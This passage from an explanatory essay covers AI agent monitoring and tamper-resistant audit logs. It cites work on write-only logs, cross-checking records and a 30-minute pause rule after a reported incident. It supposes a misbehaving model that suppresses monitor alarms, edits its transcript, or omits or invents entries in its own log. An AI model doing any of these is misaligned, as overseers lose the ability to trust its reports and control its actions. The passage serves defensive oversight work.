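
If such tampering is possible, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. In the Bayes example, where 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the probability of misbehaviour is about 0.1% when the healthy monitor raises no alarm. If a misbehaving model could suppress half of the alarms it would otherwise cause, that probability would be almost 0.6%. An operator who proves that the monitor is broken also can't clear the model until they know what broke the monitor.

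The records that the cross-checks depend on, from the anchor labels to the action logs, must therefore be out of the model's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. It recommends storage that only the agent's runtime software can write to, and where entries can be added but not changed.

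Protecting old entries is not enough if the agent decides what to record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes an intact log from a complete one. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has changed an entry, but they can't reveal an event that the agent never recorded.

Zhao's remedy is to compare records from different sources. In a hypothetical example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the server that issues permissions has no record of approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. If the server's log for that hour is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the email was approved.

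*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's whole run. A process outside the agent's software logs every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares this log with the agent's own record. Entries missing from the agent's record were omitted, and entries that appear only there were invented or altered. The comparison is left to a program because giving examiners the outside log as well as the agent's record did not improve their answers. The outside log proves what the model wrote, but not that it was true.

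*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a full log may hold personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it a valuable target. The operator therefore has to restrict who can read the log as well as who can change it.

Protected records matter most when someone has to clear an alarm quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. They had traced the alert to real agent activity, so they misjudged how much was at stake, not whether the monitor worked. Under OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also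 setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule makes a pause the default, which fits a low threshold for acting, but a fast agent could still do a lot of damage in half an hour. The rule also works only if staff have evidence they can trust. A clean transcript that the agent could have edited doesn't show that an alert is false, so if staff have nothing better after 30 minutes, they should pause the agent.
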